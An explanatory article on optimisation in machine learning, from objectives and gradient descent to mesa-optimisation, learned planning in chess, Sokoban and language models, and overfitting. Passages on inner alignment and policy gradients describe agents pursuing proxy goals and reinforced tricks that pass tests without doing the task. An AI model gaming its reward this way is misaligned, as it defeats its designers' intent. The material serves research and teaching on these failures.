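# Optimisation in machine learning: searching for the best solution under an objective

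## What an optimisation problem consists of

Optimisation is the search for the best member of a set of candidates, as judged by a stated measure. Investors use it to choose trades, airlines to draw up schedules, and engineers to set the control surfaces of an aircraft. Machine learning depends on it throughout. Designers choose a measure of performance and let an algorithm search for a program that does well on it, rather than writing the program's rules by hand. In most current systems that program is a neural network, a large formula whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

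The search rarely finds the best candidate, and the measure rarely matches exactly what the designers want. These difficulties interact, because a stronger search makes better use of a good measure but is also more likely to find candidates that a bad measure scores too highly.

### Search space, objective and constraints

The search space is the set of candidates the search may choose from. The objective is a function that gives each candidate a number, and the task is to find a candidate that makes that number as high or as low as possible. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), a paper on the theory of search algorithms, writes the objective as f: X → Y, where X is the search space and Y is a set of real numbers, and notes that other authors call f a "cost function" or a "fitness function". In machine learning, people mostly call the objective a loss when lower is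 better (usually an average error over examples) and a reward when higher is better. The choice between minimising and maximising matters little, because flipping the sign of an objective turns one kind of problem into the other, as the textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* points out.

Many problems also have constraints, which are conditions that a candidate must meet. A candidate that meets all of them is called feasible. The standard form in *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, is to minimise f₀(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and gᵢ(x) = 0. For example, an experiment in *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (2026) instructs an AI agent to find the point with the lowest score in a space of 15 variables, each with its own bounds, without breaking a hard limit. The search space is every setting of the 15 variables within their bounds, the score is the objective,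 and the limit is the constraint. A point that breaks the limit ranks below any point that respects it, even if its score is much better.

A global optimum is a candidate that no other in the search space beats, while a local optimum only has to be unbeaten by its near neighbours. *Optimization and Deep Learning* illustrates the difference with the function f(x) = x·cos(πx) for x between −1 and 2. Its curve has two valleys, with lowest points near x = −0.27, where f is about −0.18, and near x = 1.09, where f is about −1.05. A search that starts at −0.5 and only steps downhill stops in the shallower valley, because no small step from there lowers f.

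The notation min f means the lowest value of f, here −1.05. The notation argmin f means the candidate that gives this value, here 1.09, and argmax f means the candidate that gives the highest value. Someone who trains a model wants the argmin (the weights) rather than the min (the loss), because the weights are what they will use. Strictly, argmin f is a set, because several candidates can tie. Ties are common in neural networks because reordering the units in a layer, together with their connections, does not change the function the network computes. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 such orderings. Some objectives have no optimum. For example, 2x has no highest value over the real numbers.

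Training can be written compactly as finding argmin L(θ), where θ is the list of weights and L is the loss. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that such compact notation hides many modelling choices. Designers choose the data and may also choose a surrogate loss, an easier function that stands in for the one of interest. For instance, most tiny changes to the weights leave classification accuracy unchanged, so a downhill search has no slope to follow, and designers train on a smoother measure of error instead.

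### Three meanings of "optimise"

Machine-learning writers use "optimise" to mean improving a score, running an optimiser, or reaching the optimum. Only the last meaning implies that no better solution exists.

An engineer who "optimises" a spam filter by cutting its errors from 5% to 4% has improved it but may not have found the best one. Compiler writers had used the word this way for so long that when Alexia Massalin built a system in 1987 to search for the best possible sequence of machine instructions, she had to coin the word "superoptimiser" for it.

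*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines an optimiser by the procedure it carries out, not by its results. Learning algorithms are optimisers under this definition because they search through a space of possible parameters. If a system's behaviour happens to maximise something, that alone does not make it an optimiser. For example, a chess program that looks up its endgame moves in a stored table of perfect moves plays the endgame perfectly without searching.

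The claim that a search reached the optimum covers every candidate, including those the search never tried, so it needs a proof. Boyd and colleagues ask of optimisation problems in general, "Can you solve it?", and answer "generally, no". Their exception is convex problems, where the objective curves upward like a bowl and any local minimum is also the global one. Neural network training is not convex, and they list it under local methods, which "provide no information about how suboptimal the point found is".

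Different meanings of "best" are easy to confuse. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook as *Optimization and Deep Learning*, describes the designer as using data to find "the best possible parameter values", followed immediately by an explanation that these are the values that improve performance. This confusion does a beginner no harm, but it matters more when a developer reports an "optimal" prompt or plan. Shu (2026), in *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems*, calls the mistake false globality and distinguishes between the best candidate a search visited, the best it could have reached with its tools and budget, and the best in the whole space.

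Shu also ran a small test of the gap between them. The search space held only 101 candidates, so he could find the true optimum by checking every one. He built 270 cost landscapes, most with more than one valley, and ran seven search methods 35 times on each. A method that accepted only local improvements reached the right valley in 20.7% of runs and the exact optimum in 20.5%, so it almost always found the optimum once it was in the right valley. Drawing candidates at random from the whole space reached the right valley in 99.1% of runs but the exact optimum in only 36.6%. Shu designed these landscapes himself, partly to trap local methods, so the percentages don't measure how often real training gets stuck. All the local runs were optimisation, but a user who saw only the final scores could not have told which fifth of them had found the optimum.

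### Where the searches happen

The most familiar search in machine learning is over a network's weights. Each candidate is one setting of all the weights, the objective is the loss on the training examples, and the usual optimiser is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

People often run a second search over training settings, such as the size of the weight updates or the number of layers. An engineer might train twenty networks with different settings and keep the one with the lowest error on data held back from training. Testing each candidate takes a whole training run, so people try few of them.

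Search can also run over a finished model's outputs, leaving its weights unchanged. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws several answers to one question (say, 16), scores each, and shows the user the one with the highest score.

A search space can also consist of programs. For a superoptimiser, the candidates are short sequences of machine instructions, the constraint is that a sequence must compute the same result as the original code, and the objective is to minimise length. If the search tries every sequence from the shortest upwards and can prove that two programs are equivalent, the first valid sequence it finds is guaranteed to be a global optimum, unlike the result of training a neural network.

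Prompts, the written instructions given to a language model, behave much like programs in this respect. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) starts from a seed prompt, applies rewriting operations to produce variants, scores each on a set of development examples, and keeps the one with the highest score. It then tests that prompt on fresh examples. Shu's distinction applies here because such a search may find the best prompt that its rewriting operations can produce and still miss a much better one that they cannot.

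### True goals, proxies, reward models and policies

The true goal is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy is the measurable objective that the search optimises instead. Any difference between the two is a specification error.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes normal practice as specifying "an objective function that captures what we want the system to do". Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that in most real applications the objective is only a proxy for the developer's intent, because high-level human goals are hard to put into formal mathematics. They think it is practically impossible to state something like human preferences exactly. How closely the objective matches the intent depends on the task. In chess the goal is to win, and the rules define winning, but nobody has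 a comparable rule for what makes an answer helpful.

People used proxies long before machine learning. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978) recalls Herbert Simon's study of how Milwaukee ran its public playgrounds in 1934 and 1935. The heads of the two responsible agencies seemed to agree about the programme's aims but argued constantly over money. Neither could measure how much a dollar spent on maintenance or play supervision contributed to those aims, so each judged spending by a nearer goal that he could connect to his own work. The public works administrator wanted a well-kept green space, and the recreation administrator wanted a place where children played with adult help. Simon thought people throughout organisations substitute a nearer goal when they cannot connect the original one to particular actions, and his reasoning also applies to machine learning.

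Even the plain training loss is a mild form of proxy, because it measures error on the training examples while the designer cares about error on new ones. *Optimization and Deep Learning* shows the effect by adding a small ripple to the two-valley curve to imitate a limited sample of data. The ripple moves the lowest point from about 1.1 to about 1.0, so even perfect minimisation of the rippled curve lands slightly off the minimum of the smooth one.

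For open-ended tasks such as writing summaries, developers often use a reward model as the proxy, which is a network that predicts how good an output is. To build one, researchers might show people pairs of summaries of the same article, record which summary they prefer in each pair, and train a network to predict those preferences. The trained network takes in an article and a summary and outputs a single number as the summary's score. The score can be wrong if raters in a hurry preferred fluent summaries that contained false claims, or if the network mispredicts raters' preferences on text unlike its training data.

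The reward model scores outputs that a policy produces. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each output or action in a situation. For a robot, the situation might be a camera image and the action an arm movement. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the policy gives a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. A developer can change the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable, or leave the weights unchanged and select high-scoring outputs from those the policy produces.

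### Satisficing, and an example with five summaries

A search can aim for a solution that is good enough rather than the best one. Simon proposed in the 1950s that people facing a choice form an aspiration, an idea of how good an alternative they ought to find, and choose the first one they find that meets it. He called this satisficing. The aspiration can rise when good alternatives are plentiful and fall when they are scarce.

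The test-generation tool *PSY-TaLiRo* (2021) has a satisficing mode and a minimisation mode, which differ only in when the search stops. The tool searches for inputs that make a machine's control system break a requirement, and it gives each input a robustness value, which is negative when the requirement fails. In satisficing mode, the search stops at the first negative value. In minimisation mode, it continues looking for lower values until the budget runs out.

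Simon proposed satisficing because optimising takes too much calculation for decision-makers, who cannot list every alternative or work out every consequence. But he also saw that an optimum is only as good as the model behind it. He and three colleagues had worked out a production rule for a factory by assuming that all its costs were quadratic, which made the best rule easy to compute. The rule was optimal for that simplified world and, in his words, "at best" satisfactory for the real one. *Satisficing*, a survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature* of more than sixty years of research, finds that satisficing typically does worse than optimising under risk, where the chooser knows the odds, but can do very well under uncertainty, where the chooser does not.

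A flawed proxy is another reason to consider it. Suppose a policy writes five summaries of an article, a reward model scores them, and we know what each is worth to readers on the same scale.

| Summary | Reward model's score | Worth to readers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 8 |
| E | 9 | 3 |

The reward model's scores are accurate for A, B and D and nearly accurate for C. Its score for E is far too high; E may confidently state something the article never claimed. Choosing the summary with the highest score (the argmax) selects E, which is worth only 3 to readers. Choosing at random among the summaries that score at least 7 gives B, C, D or E with equal probability, for an average worth of (7 + 6 + 8 + 3) / 4 = 6.

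The satisficer has not spotted the error and still picks E one time in four. The standard of 7 does not improve the average here, because a random pick from all five summaries is also worth 6 on average. A stricter standard gives worse results. At 8 the average falls to 5.5, and at 9 only E qualifies.

This invented case shows that choosing the top score can do worse than accepting a good enough one, though it won't always. If E were worth 9 to readers, choosing the top score would yield 9, while accepting any option that met the standard of 7 would yield only 7.5 on average. Which approach does better depends on whether the proxy's large errors are among its highest scores.

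## How training lowers a loss, and what that does to the model

### Gradient descent on a single weight

Gradient descent lowers a loss by repeating a short calculation. It computes the loss at the current weights, finds the slope of the loss for each weight, moves every weight a small step downhill, and starts again from the new position. A weight's slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, so a positive slope calls for a smaller weight and a negative slope for a larger one. The list of all the slopes is the gradient, written ∇L, and the whole rule fits on one line:

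w ← w − η∇L(w)

The engineer chooses the number η, called the step size or learning rate. *Theory of Deep Learning*, a draft textbook, justifies the rule by replacing the loss near the current point with a straight-line approximation. Among all moves of the same short length, the one directly against the gradient lowers that approximation the most.

The loss L(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w, for example, has one weight, w, and its slope is 4w(w² − 1) + 0.3. The curve has a valley on each side of zero, and the term 0.3w makes the left valley deeper. Suppose the search starts at w = 1.5 with a step size of 0.05.

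| Step | w | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.01 | 7.80 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.39 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

The first slope is 7.80, so w moves left by 0.05 × 7.80 = 0.39 and arrives at 1.11. The moves then get shorter because the slope flattens, although η stays fixed. The search settles near w = 0.96, where the loss is about 0.29, even though the lowest loss, about −0.31, is near w = −1.04. A hill between the two valleys peaks near w = 0.08 at a loss of about 1.01, and small downhill steps from the right never cross it.

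With a larger step size of η = 0.3, the first step takes w from 1.5 to −0.84, which happens to clear the hill, but w then jumps back and forth between roughly −0.5 and −1.2 and never settles. Near the bottom of a valley, a loss is close to a parabola, and each step multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the curvature (how fast the slope changes). Any η above 2/λ therefore overshoots there and leaves w further from the bottom. In the left valley λ is about 8.9, so a step size of 0.3 multiplies the distance by about −1.7, which puts w on the other side of the bottom and further away. A step size of 0.05 multiplies it by about 0.56 and brings w steadily closer. *Theory of Deep Learning* also proves that if the curvature never exceeds K in size, any η below 1/(2K) lowers the loss at every step until the slope is zero.

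Engineers usually stop training a real network before the slope of the loss reaches zero, either because the computing budget has run out or because the error on held-out data has stopped improving.

### Billions of weights, random batches, Adam and Muon

The same rule applies to a large network with billions of weights. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the loss through the layers and finds the slope for every weight in a single pass.

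Calculating an exact gradient requires running every training example through the network, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of examples. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates the gradient from a small random batch. With a million examples and batches of 100, one exact step takes as much computation as 10,000 estimated ones, and the estimates can be reasonably accurate when the examples resemble each other. *Optimization and Deep Learning* points out that the random variation between batches can even help, by moving the weights out of a shallow local minimum.

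A single step size for all weights works poorly when the loss curves sharply in one direction and gently in another. Suppose the curvatures are 100 and 1. A step size of η = 0.005 is safe in the steep direction, where it halves the distance to the bottom at every step. In the gentle direction it removes only 0.5% of the distance per step, so halving the distance takes about 140 steps. One remedy is momentum, which moves the weights along a running sum of past gradients, so that small gradients in a consistent direction accumulate. Another is to give each weight its own step size.

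Adam, for years the standard optimiser for large networks, combines both remedies. For each weight, it keeps a running average of recent slopes and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight whose slopes are small but consistent then moves about as far as one whose slopes are large. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and adjusts each update so that it has about equal strength in all the matrix's independent directions. Both optimisers change the speed and route of the search, which can affect where it ends, but they leave the objective unchanged.

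### Why training minimises cross-entropy when the designer wants accuracy

All these methods need a slope to follow, and some losses have almost none. *Optimization and Deep Learning* gives the example of minimising tanh(x), an S-shaped curve, from x = 4. The slope there is only 0.0013, so the search barely moves. Classification accuracy has almost no slope anywhere, so designers train on a surrogate loss instead.

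The usual surrogate for accuracy is cross-entropy. For one example, it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Suppose a spam filter gives the correct label a probability of 0.40, and a small change to the weights raises this to 0.41. The filter still gets the email wrong, so its accuracy is unchanged, but its cross-entropy falls from 0.916 to 0.892. Gradient descent can follow that small improvement, and many like it will eventually raise p above 0.5. Language models use the same loss in pretraining, their first and longest stage of training, with the next word fragment as the correct label.

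Cross-entropy is a sensible stand-in for the error rate because it sets an upper limit on it. When a classifier gets an example wrong, some other label has at least as much probability as the correct one. The correct label's probability p is then at most 0.5, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2 (about 0.693). The error rate therefore cannot exceed the average cross-entropy divided by 0.693. If the average over a set of examples is 0.05, the classifier gets at most about 7% of them wrong.

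The two measures can still rank models differently. Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same ten examples, each with two possible labels. The first gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 every time, so it makes no errors, and its average cross-entropy is 0.51. The second gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on nine examples and 0.01 on the tenth. It makes one error, but its average cross-entropy is only 0.47. Training on cross-entropy favours the second classifier, although a designer who cares only about accuracy would choose the first.

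### Policy gradients: learning from a score

Some objectives give no slope at all. A person rates an answer 7 out of 10, or a game ends in a win, and the number carries no information about how each weight should change. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to earn reward, has to work with such numbers. Policy-gradient methods get around the problem by using the policy's own probabilities, which do have slopes. They sample some outputs, score them, and change the weights so that outputs with above-average scores become more probable and those with below-average scores become less so. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, each sampled output y contributes this change:

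η (R − b) ∇ log π(y)

R is the reward for output y, b is a baseline such as the batch's average reward, and π(y) is the probability the policy gave to y. The gradient of log π(y) points in the direction that makes y more probable, and the sign and size of R − b determine whether the update moves that way and how far. PPO, a widely used refinement, limits how much one update can change the probabilities.

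In an invented example, a policy can answer a question with A, B or C, with one adjustable weight for each answer and η = 1. For each batch, it draws ten answers and averages their contributions. A typical batch holds seven As and three Bs. C earns by far the most reward, but the policy gives it a probability of only 1%, so about nine batches in ten contain no C.

| Answer | Reward | Probability before | After a batch of 7 A, 3 B | After a batch of 7 A, 2 B, 1 C |
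|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| B | 2 | 29% | 38% | 45% |
| C | 10 | 1% | 1.1% | 3.5% |

Sampling C just once more than triples its probability. If the policy doesn't sample C, the update makes B more probable because B beat the average of what the policy tried, and C's high reward has no effect on the weights. If B keeps gaining probability before C is sampled, C becomes even rarer. The same applies to every answer a language model could write but almost never does. A policy-gradient method can only reinforce what the policy samples, so the starting policy matters a great deal. The method also reinforces any sampled output that earns a high score, including tricks that pass a test without doing the task.

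### Produced by optimisation, or carrying it out

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the model computes outputs from inputs without using the loss or reward function. People still often describe a trained model as maximising its reward or minimising its loss, a habit that Maier and colleagues trace even to a leading textbook on reinforcement learning.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Evan Hubinger and four colleagues use a bottle cap to show that something can be optimised without being an optimiser. The cap's designer searched for a way to keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself does no searching. Similarly, training optimises most image classifiers for low error, but they do no optimisation of their own.

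However, a network could learn to search for outputs that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system", and the paper would then count it as an optimiser too. The paper calls the training algorithm the base optimiser and its objective the base objective. A trained network that is itself an optimiser is a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below"), and its objective is the mesa-objective. Training finds a mesa-objective that led to good scores on the training data, without anyone writing it down.

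The paper's example is an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there, so the training scores can't be used to tell whether an agent searches for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that searches for red things would navigate competently to the wrong place. Inner alignment, as the paper uses the term, means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the separate task of making the base objective match what the designers want, and failure at that task is the specification error described in the previous section.

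The case for expecting such networks rests on variety. A training algorithm that prepares a fixed response for every situation has to spread its effort over all of them, whereas a network that searches when it meets a situation can put all its effort into that one. Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a small model. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates, and the environment contains N situations that each need a different policy. Producing a network that does x bits of its own searching costs f(x). Each situation then receives

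(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and training favours the x that makes this largest. Suppose, purely for illustration, that P = 100 and f(x) = x². With 2 situations the best x is 1, so training does nearly all the work in advance. With 10 situations the best x is 5. With 20 or more it is 10, and the whole budget goes into producing a searcher.

The paper calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions and gives several counterarguments. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a model trained on it gains nothing from search. Search also takes time, and a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of computation steps. The counterargument most relevant to gradient descent is that half a search algorithm may be no better than none. In that case, no path of small improvements leads to a complete one, just as none led from the right valley to the left in the example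 above.

### Whether reward is what a trained agent seeks

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by Alex Turner, argues against the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting reward. The definition concerns only behaviour, so an agent could meet it without searching or explicitly representing reward. Turner limits his claim to policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE.

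His best argument is that reward enters the update rule only as a multiplier, which strengthens whatever computation led to the output. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The updates strengthen the computations that were active at the time, such as those that recognise trash and pick it up. The robot might also get reward by pressing the button itself, but if it has never done so or acted on a prediction of reward, the updates have no such behaviour to strengthen.

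Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that aim at reward. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but people do not generally aim to spread theirs. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always came with reward in training, as redness did in the maze.

Theorems that guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy assume that the agent tries every action often enough. An agent in the real world cannot do that, and would destroy itself if it tried, so these theorems do not show that it will learn such a policy.

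Other replies are stronger. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by the essay, reports that the writer Gwern argued reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. He has a good case for systems that plan with a model of their environment. A program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the best one is literally optimising predicted reward, because its designers built that search into it.

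Language models raise another difficulty because they have read about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before their first policy-gradient update, whereas the robot in Turner's example starts with no concept of reward. Their sampled outputs may therefore already include reasoning about how to score well, and training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point.

A narrower version of his thesis still holds and is useful. Training with a reward does not by definition produce an agent that seeks the reward, so anyone who claims that a particular agent seeks it needs evidence about that agent.

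### Look-ahead in a chess network

A program can play well without searching, as the chess program with stored endgame moves does, so good play alone is not evidence of search. To look for search, researchers examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and change them to see what happens.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. They used only the network that proposes moves, without the search. This network has 109 million weights in 15 layers and processes each position once. From 900,000 puzzles they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough to solve them.

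For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board on which the best move was different. They then copied activations from the altered board into Leela's calculation for the original board, one square at a time. If Leela looks ahead to its second move (the third, counting the opponent's reply), the square where that piece will land should already affect the calculation. Replacing the activations on that square in one of the middle layers did lower the log-odds of the correct move, by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most sensitive averaged a reduction of only 0.55.

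The team also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict this future move from Leela's activations. It predicted the move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. So the information was in Leela's activations, and the probe did not compute it alone.

This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in hard tactical positions, but weaker evidence of search in the sense used here, because the experiments followed one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

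*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), a follow-up on the same network, showed that Leela can find the correct move and still play a different one. The study converted the activations at each layer into move probabilities to show what Leela would have played had it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer, but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles led to forced checkmate. The earlier study's tests showed the look-ahead working normally, and in 97% of cases the part of Leela that estimates winning chances rated the position after the correct move more highly than the position after the move it played.

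Leela seems to lose these solutions because its late layers shift towards safer play, and most of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safer play, Leela played the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

The training objective would have put almost all its weight on the correct move in these positions, so it did not cause the errors. Sandmann and colleagues attribute them to habits that make sense across most training games but fail in rare tactical positions. So even when a network computes something like a search, other parts of it can determine the output.

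### Planning in Sokoban agents

The fullest evidence of learned search comes from studies of agents trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents are recurrent networks, which run the same layers several times before each move. They learned by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a simulator of the game or a planning program.

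Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict from each square's activations whether the agent would later step there, and whether it would push a box from there and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, these routes predicted its later moves more accurately, as one would expect if it were refining a plan.

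The researchers then tried to change the agent's plans in levels they designed with a short route and a long one. They altered the activations to mark the short route's squares as never to be entered. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. When the routes involved pushing a box, the figure was 56% to 81%. Similar changes in random directions succeeded at most 34% of the time on average.

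In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They found 59 channels (grids of activations with one number per square) in which a high value means a box or the agent will move off that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%.

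The network builds its plan by extending routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it. When two routes compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The researchers used this understanding to get the agent, which had trained on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4.

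Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a genuine mesa-optimiser, and that its learned values differ from the reward that trained it. The reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, so shorter solutions earned more, but the channels do not record a route's length. The agent usually chooses short routes only because they connect box and target sooner. The researchers made it choose the longer of two routes by interfering with this process.

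The claim that the network searches is convincing, since it generates alternative routes, discards blocked ones and keeps one of the rest. Whether it has an "explicitly represented" objective is more debatable. The same activations store the route and serve as its score, and the researchers list ways in which these activations differ from an ordinary value function. The gap between reward and learned values was harmless here, because on most levels the first route to connect is also the shortest.

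### Planning in language models

Evidence from language models is newer and more modest. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet, it represents the rhyming word before it starts the second line, then writes the line to lead up to that word. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes an independent replication on open models.

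In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its activations represent a future word, and that representation both causes the model to produce the word and shapes the words leading up to it. They tested the Qwen-3 family of open models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", the model must already represent "accountant". All the models did well when "a" was correct, but the two smallest always chose "a". Among the five models analysed in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Removing the activations that represented the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely, and boosting them fivefold corrected many failures.

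This planning spans only a word or two. In couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time, but Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence that the planned rhyme shaped the rest of the line. Preparing one noun in advance also falls well short of comparing plans and keeping the best.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, that carry out depth-first search. This algorithm follows one branch of a graph to its end before backing up to try another. With k layers, the construction can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps for 6 layers and 129 for 10. The paper also proves that gradient-based training can reach this construction, so the reachability objection does not hold for every search algorithm. The proof relies on carefully chosen training examples with written-out reasoning steps,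 and it does not show whether training on ordinary text would also reach this construction.

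## How close training gets to the best solution, and which one it picks

### Three sources of excess loss

A trained model almost always does worse on new examples than the best possible model would. Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* divides that shortfall into three errors. It distinguishes the training loss, the average loss on the training examples, from the expected loss, the average loss over all the examples the model could be given in use. Designers can compute only the training loss.

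Suppose a courier company wants to predict how many minutes a delivery will take. Half its deliveries go to nearby addresses and take 8 minutes on average, and half go to distant addresses and take 12. Times vary around each average with a variance of 5. The company's model predicts the same number for every delivery, and the loss is the squared error. The company has recorded only a few deliveries, which happen to average 13 minutes. Gradient descent starts from a guess of 20 and stops at 14.

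| Predictor | Prediction | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all | 8 if nearby, 12 if distant | L₁ = 5 |
| Best the model can represent | 10 | L₂ = 9 |
| Lowest training loss | 13 | L₃ = 18 |
| Returned by training | 14 | L₄ = 25 |

The excess loss is the gap between the last row and the first, and it splits as follows:

L₄ − L₁ = (L₂ − L₁) + (L₃ − L₂) + (L₄ − L₃)

The first bracket is the approximation error, here 4, which arises because the model cannot take distance into account. The second is the estimation error, here 9, which arises because the recorded deliveries were slower than usual. The third is the optimisation error, here 7, which arises because the search stopped before it reached the lowest training loss. The three errors add up to the excess of 20.

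A more flexible model reduces the approximation error, more examples reduce the estimation error, and more training steps reduce the optimisation error. But a more flexible model usually raises the estimation error, because it can also fit random variation in a small sample. Extra examples and extra steps both take computing time, so increasing one can leave less time for the other.

### The Objective Satisfaction Assumption

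Maier and colleagues call the belief that a trained model satisfies its objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". Their formal version requires the trained model to have the lowest expected loss of any function, so that L₄ equals L₁. They argue that this fails in practice because none of the three errors can be negative and, in realistic training, none is zero.

The approximation error cannot be negative because L₁ is the lowest expected loss of any predictor. The estimation error cannot be negative either, because L₂ is the lowest expected loss the model can reach, and the model can represent the predictor with the lowest training loss. The optimisation error can be negative, because the predictor with the lowest training loss need not have the lowest expected loss, and a search that misses it may find one with a lower expected loss.

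This happens in the courier example if gradient descent starts from 0 instead of 20. The prediction then rises towards 13 and passes 10 on the way. If the search stops at 11, the expected loss is 10. Training on to 13 would raise it to 18, so the optimisation error at 11 is 10 − 18 = −8.

If the search stopped at exactly 10, the optimisation error of −9 would cancel the estimation error of 9. If all deliveries also took the same time on average, the approximation error would be zero. The trained model would then satisfy the assumption, even though its optimisation and estimation errors were not zero.

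Bottou and Bousquet avoid this problem. They let the search stop once the training loss is within a tolerance ρ of its minimum, and that gap can't be negative. They define the optimisation error using the expected loss instead, but don't claim that this error is always positive.

Maier and colleagues' conclusion still holds despite the mistake. The sum of the estimation and optimisation errors cannot be negative, because the model can represent the predictor that training returns. The sum is zero only if training finds a best representable predictor, which would be a remarkable coincidence in a large network. However, a positive sum can be of any size. A model with an excess loss of 0.0001 violates the assumption just as a useless model does, so their subsequent case for limiting optimisation needs further premises.

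### Overfitting and early stopping

The training loss is itself a proxy, so minimising it can make a model worse. A model overfits when training fits it to features of the training sample that do not hold more widely, as happens to the courier's model between 10 and 13.

A training sample can differ from the world systematically as well as by chance. Maier and colleagues describe a vision model that learns to recognise insects from photographs taken in nature. Most of the photographs show foliage behind the insect, so the model may rely on foliage and fail when an insect sits on an unusual background. Training longer on the same photographs would not correct this.

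Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* explains that neural networks are often flexible enough to fit every example in a dataset of millions, even when the labels are random. A network that completely overfits random labels makes no training errors but can do no better than chance on new examples. A perfect training score is weak evidence that a model has learned anything general.

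When a dataset contains some wrong labels, networks tend to fit the correctly labelled examples first and the mislabelled ones later. Early stopping offers some protection against the wrong labels by ending training between these two stages. An engineer measures the error on held-out examples after each pass through the training data (an epoch) and stops when that error has not improved for a chosen number of epochs, called the patience.

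| Epoch | Training error | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% |
| 2 | 12% | 15% |
| 3 | 8% | 12% |
| 4 | 5% | 13% |
| 5 | 3% | 14% |
| 6 | 1% | 16% |

In this invented run, training stops after epoch 6 because the patience is set to three, and the engineer keeps the weights from epoch 3. Although the engineer has a network with a training error of 1%, they choose one with 8% because it does better on examples that neither network was trained on.

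How much early stopping helps depends on the data. Dive into Deep Learning calls it crucial when labels contain errors or when outcomes vary for reasons the inputs do not capture, as in predicting which patients will die. It helps little when the classes are cleanly separable, as with photographs of cats and dogs.

Early stopping can matter more when an optimiser is better at reducing the training loss. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with a version of L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss. With early stopping, the two performed about equally well on test data. L-BFGS could also reach a much lower training loss, but the resulting networks overfitted and did poorly on new data.

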